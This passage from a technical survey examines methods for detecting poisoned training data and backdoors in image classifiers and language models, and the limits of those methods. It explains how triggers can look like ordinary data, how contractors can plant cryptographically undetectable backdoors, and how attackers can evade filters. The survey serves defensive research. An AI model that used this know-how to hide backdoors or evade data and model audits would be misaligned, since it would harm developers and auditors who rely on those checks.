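Here sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the image being tested and verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much more weight the closest matches get. The method removes the tested image if ĝ is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and the tested image has a similarity of 0.6 to all 20 clean examples. If its similarity to the two poisoned examples is 0.9, ĝ is 0.83 and the method removes it. If its similarity to them is only 0.7, ĝ is 0.27 and the method keeps it.

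In tests with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, the method found at least 480 on average for each of three targeted attacks. After the flagged images were removed, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Between 49% and 65% of the removed images were poisoned, so the false-positive rate was roughly 0.55% to 1%. That rate is workable when 1% of the data is poisoned, but at the base rate in the 10-million-document example, fewer than 0.5% of the removed documents would be poisoned. The method was also weaker against four backdoor attacks, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

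Finding the two poisoned examples may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues took them from a dataset in which they knew which images were poisoned. If 1% of images are poisoned, a defender checking at random would need to examine about 200 to find two, assuming the check never fails. If the check misses 86% of poisoned images, as the professional labellers did, the number rises to about 1,400. With 250 poisoned documents in 10 million, a defender with a perfect check would still need to examine about 80,000 documents. *SAGE* is therefore better suited to cleaning up after a known incident than to looking for the first sign of one. Han and colleagues also didn't test what happens if one of the verified clean images is actually poisoned.

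A defender can also set aside a small clean dataset. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) assumes 250 to 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10, which a defender could photograph and label or get from a trustworthy source. If 250 scores were the baseline for p-values, the lowest possible false-positive rate would be 0.4%. The paper's method, confusion training, gives the clean images random labels and trains a model on them together with the suspect data, rather than using them to set a range of normal values. The random labels prevent the model from learning what the classes normally look like, but it can still learn the link between a trigger and its label, so the suspect examples it classifies as labelled are probably poisoned.

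Confusion training gets much more out of a small clean set, but its results depend on the attack. When Han and colleagues compared it with their own method, it cut the success rate of one clean-label backdoor from 91% to 10%, but reduced another's only from 90% to 81%.

A clean reference model can also replace clean data. CleanGen and the method of Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea both use one to judge a suspect model's output, but someone must first establish that the reference model is clean. The NSA and its partners recommend that foundation model developers certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. A developer that failed to detect poison in its data could still honestly certify this.

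Records of where data came from are useful for all of these methods. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, shows whether the file has changed since the hash was recorded, and a digital signature shows who vouched for it. Source records also let the operator find related items once one turns out to be poisoned. But an attacker's web page can have an accurate source record. The guidance warns that organisations can't assume web-scale datasets are clean, and that metadata about a file's origin doesn't show whether the file's content is true.

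### Auditing without clean data

Auditors often have no trusted data. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work gives the defender unrealistic advantages, such as curated clean datasets or a clean model from the same family. An outside auditor who downloads a model usually has neither, and an attacker inside a company may have deleted the poisoned data. The paper therefore assumes that the auditor has only the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for.

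Researchers built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, or write negatively, in some cases only about one particular person. The simplest detection method adds each of about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts, which produces about 3.6 million responses per model. It then ranks the tokens by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour. The results for the other tokens serve as a baseline from the same model.

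The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Gradient-based search methods never found it. They found strings that broke the model's safeguards in general but were unrelated to the backdoor.

The ranking results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. An auditor could test every token in the vocabulary, but with a list of 24,000 tokens, a two-token trigger would have 576 million possible combinations. The backdoor that reacts to a particular person has no fixed trigger word to find.

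Ranking first also isn't enough to raise an alarm, since some token ranks first in every clean model. In one model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random tokens produced the unwanted label, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model whose safeguards fail this easily is itself suspicious, but it could also be poorly trained.

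They reduced these false alarms by also measuring how strongly the internal signal for a behaviour such as refusal depends on the input and the parameters together. Adding a planted trigger to a prompt lowered this measure, whereas adding most other effective tokens did not. Discarding tokens that left it above 80% of its value without the token removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all of the triggers. An auditor can make this comparison without a clean model. But the researchers knew which tokens were the triggers, and the paper also mentions a limit of 70%, so it is unclear how an auditor would choose the cut-off for an unfamiliar model.

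Some of the other warning signs in *ToxScreen* do require a clean model for comparison. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with copies fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. The backdoored models scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, though their average over four tests stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean copies' average. An auditor who has only the suspect model can run TruthfulQA, but can't tell what the model's score would have been without a backdoor.

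## Poisons that look like ordinary data

Even a large, clean, up-to-date baseline is useless if poisoned data gets the same scores as clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that choosing a different score would not be enough to solve this problem. In one of their examples, some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, wear hats. Every label is correct, but a classifier trained on these photographs is more likely to predict "cat" when a photograph contains a hat, so the hat works as a trigger.

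Khaddaj and colleagues added the hats themselves, but honest photographers could have supplied the same pictures. A detector that receives only the dataset has to return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Records of who supplied the photographs might distinguish the two cases.

Some triggers exist without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. They find four such assumptions in existing defences:

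| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal features | The attacker knows the defence and makes the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size | The trigger is a large but natural-looking object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
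| Common features alone are enough for good accuracy | The model also needs features that few examples contain |

### Treating the trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". Its support is the set of training examples that have it. To define strength, they imagine training many models on random parts of the dataset. Let g(k) be the average output on unseen examples with the feature, over models that trained on exactly k examples with it. The output here is the margin, roughly the labelled class's lead over the others. The strength of the feature at k is then

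s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the 401st hat raises the average margin on other photographs with hats from 2.00 to 2.01, the strength at 400 is 0.01.

Suppose p training examples contain the trigger, and each model trains on a share α of the dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that at k = αp, the trigger is stronger than every other feature with a support of size p, by at least some margin δ. They justify this by the attack's success. The trigger does little without poisoned examples and works well with all of them, so s(k) must be large for some k in between. They add that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to design a defence that singles out the weaker one.

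The detector looks for the strongest feature without knowing what it is. It uses 100,000 small networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the margin on every other image. A candidate group's strength is approximately the average effect its members have on one another minus the average effect outsiders have on members. Finding the strongest group exactly is intractable, so the detector runs 1,000 approximate searches for each of several group sizes. It scores each image by how often the searches select it, and removes the 10% with the highest scores.

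The researchers tested eight attacks that poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the data. Without a defence, the models classified 11% to 76% of images with triggers correctly. Filtering the data and retraining the models raised this to between 83% and 85%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method by Jin and colleagues, which relies on the third assumption in the table, did slightly better against six of the attacks. It did worse against the other two, in which the poisoned images had correct labels, and accuracy on triggered images reached only 82% and 71%.

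The detector is much less precise as an alarm. When 1.5% of the images are poisoned, at most 750 of the 5,000 it removes can be poisoned, so its precision is at most 15%. It would also remove 5,000 images from a clean dataset.

The assumption failed in one of the eight tests, where 5% of the data was poisoned. The models were trained on the usual random half of the dataset, which contained so many poisoned images that they learned the trigger fully. Adding one more made no difference, so its measured strength was zero. The strength estimates separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.609, which rose to 0.993 when the models were trained on 30% of the data. The researchers could see the failure because they knew which images were poisoned, but a defender wouldn't know this.

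Natural features can also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues mention that a few photographs of a rare dog breed quickly improve accuracy on that breed, which makes the breed a strong feature. If it were stronger than the trigger, the detector could remove the dog photographs and leave the poisoned examples in the data. The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature is also doubtful for poison that only weakly affects each output, or that targets a single input and has no shared feature.

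### No detector works against every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related limit for detectors that must decide whether a dataset contains poison and are given the exact probability distribution of clean data. If the number of possible examples is infinite, for any such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than a coin toss.

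Poison can look like ordinary data because every item in it can be normal on its own. If an attacker's examples all come from a small part of the normal range, only the selection is odd. In the worst case, the only clue is that items repeat more often than they should, and repeats almost never happen when the number of possible items is vast.

Real images have a finite but enormous number of possible values. Suppose the clean and poisoned distributions of 32-by-32-pixel colour images may overlap by as little as 1%. By Pichler and colleagues' formula, guaranteeing a 10% error rate would still take a training set whose size is a number with about 3,700 digits.

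The result concerns a guarantee against every conceivable attack, so it doesn't rule out detecting particular ones, as Pichler and colleagues stress. They also observe that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, without reporting a false-positive rate for clean ones.

### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

A party that controls training can hide a backdoor far more thoroughly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a contractor to train a loan classifier. The contractor keeps a secret key that shows how to change any application slightly so that the classifier reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one.

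The first covers the case where a bank can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It applies to any classifier and assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. The bank therefore can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

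The second result holds even if the bank can inspect all the parameters and the training data. It covers random Fourier features, a simple network in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and only the last layer learns. The contractor follows the training procedure exactly, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell these numbers from untampered ones, the bank would have to solve lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard. A similar result for another one-layer network rests on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data. Methods that search for directions of unusual variance, as SEVER does with gradients, therefore fail here.

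Someone who only supplies data controls neither the random numbers nor the parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues say poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because detectors of this kind already find some of it. The bank could help protect itself by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the contractor used them, but not by checking the data more carefully.

The second result doesn't extend directly to large modern models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the result requires a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, but the weights of a pretrained model follow no known formula. Later constructions for arbitrary networks depend on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) strengthens the guarantee in another way, with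 backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however much computing power it has.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of training data can't get this kind of protection. If training on labelled examples can teach a model the secret rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was simple, the backdoored models learned it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic function, both stayed at about 50%.

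But the defender in these tests already had thousands of examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko's result applies to reconstructing a known backdoor, not to detecting an unknown one, which is what the monitor has to do.

### Plausible labels

Poisoned examples with plausible labels often lack the gap between prediction and label that would reveal them. If a two-class model gives an image of a cat with a hat, labeled "cat", a 0.95 probability of being a cat, the loss is ordinary and the last-layer gradient norm is 0.07. The norm is 1.40 for a flipped label to which the model gives a probability of 0.01.

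*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports a poisoning attack on malware detectors that learn from files labelled by antivirus software. The poisoned files were valid Windows programs whose features lay close to those of normal files. None of six existing defences, including one that filters by loss, consistently reduced the attack's success, though some did in particular cases. Most of these defences look for outlying features, abnormal losses or a common trigger, and the poisoned files evidently showed too little of these signs to be caught reliably.

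Poisoned images can still be detected when their labels are correct. Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks, four of which used correct labels. On those four, their detector's scores had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.96 because the poisoned images strongly affected one another.

### Open-ended outputs

Output entropy does not collapse with this kind of poison. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write more favourable reviews of one company's products. Where the next word could be favourable, neutral or critical, the probabilities might shift from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The entropy would fall only from 1.09 to 0.95, and the wording would still vary from review to review. ConfGuard's counter would stay at zero because no token comes near a probability of 0.99.

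Wang and colleagues designed ConfGuard for attacks that aim to produce a specific sentence, and *BackFlush* (2026) argues that ConfGuard becomes impractical when one trigger has several possible outputs. Microsoft's scanner also works best on fixed responses. Filtering the data before training may not help either. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that none of 11 data-level defences removed a poison with open-ended effects, though audits after training sometimes detected it.

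### Very few examples

When very few examples are poisoned, a monitor can't rely on signals that come from many poisoned examples acting together. In the earlier SEVER example, shifting 5% of the gradients in a shared direction raised the variance in that direction from 1 to 5.75. If the same shift affects only 250 of 10 million gradients, the variance rises to 1.0025. Across 10,000 directions, chance alone would push the largest measured variance to about 1.06, so SEVER would almost certainly pick a meaningless direction. A defender who somehow knew the right direction could still pick out nearly every poisoned example.

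Pichler and colleagues give a lower bound on the error of a detector that knows both the clean and the poisoned distribution exactly. If the dataset contains m poisoned examples on average,

error ≥ 1/2 − (m/2) × TV

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The error is the average of the false-positive rate and the share of poisoned datasets missed, so random guessing gives 50%. With TV = 0.001, even this ideal detector has an error of at least 37.5% when m = 250 and at least 49.5% when m = 10.

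Poisoned items that are individually conspicuous stay conspicuous even when there are few of them. The 250 gibberish documents in the study by Souly and colleagues differ so much from normal text that the total variation distance (TV) is close to 1, so the formula sets no limit on detecting them. Poison is hardest to find when it is both rare and close to normal data. Even poison that stands out at first can lose its gradient signal as the model learns it.

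### Making the attack more expensive

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that attackers who know how anomaly-based data filters work can defeat them. A filter can still force an attacker to supply more poison, but how much more depends on the share it catches. In the earlier example of automatic deletion, the filter caught 95% of the poison, so the attacker had to supply 20 times as much. If the poison scores exactly like clean data and the false-positive rate is 1%, the filter removes only 1% of the poison, and the attacker needs only about 1% more.

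There is good evidence that filters stop careless attacks. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, filters defeated every existing attack that was designed without them in mind. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) explains that choosing poison only for maximum damage can produce obvious outliers. *Winter Soldier* (2025) did not try to disguise its poisoned pretraining text, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of it as low quality.

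There is less evidence about careful attackers. *GradSentry* caught poison that its developers had adapted to evade it, though independent attackers might find better disguises. Without a filter, the adapted attack succeeded more than 98% of the time in all but one of the reported tests on WebQA, FreebaseQA and CoQA. In the exception, a test on WebQA, it succeeded only 66% of the time, which suggests that disguise can weaken an attack. Monitoring a second kind of signal may help, since Lyons Keenan and colleagues still detected the backdoor trained to hide from activation-based detectors.

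In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) found that using less poison makes an attack harder to detect but the resulting backdoor easier to remove. A developer can try to remove a backdoor without detecting it, by briefly retraining every model on a small trusted dataset. The paper's version of this repair worked against all the poisoning attacks tested on image classifiers and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. It needed trusted data equal to 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 2.5% of ImageNet (about 31,000). For a backdoor to survive the repair, an attacker has to use more poison, which makes the attack easier to detect.

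Like I-BAU, the repair relies on clean trusted data. The trade-off is also much weaker for attackers who control the model's parameters. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that these attackers could make backdoors both harder to detect and harder to remove than those planted through data alone.
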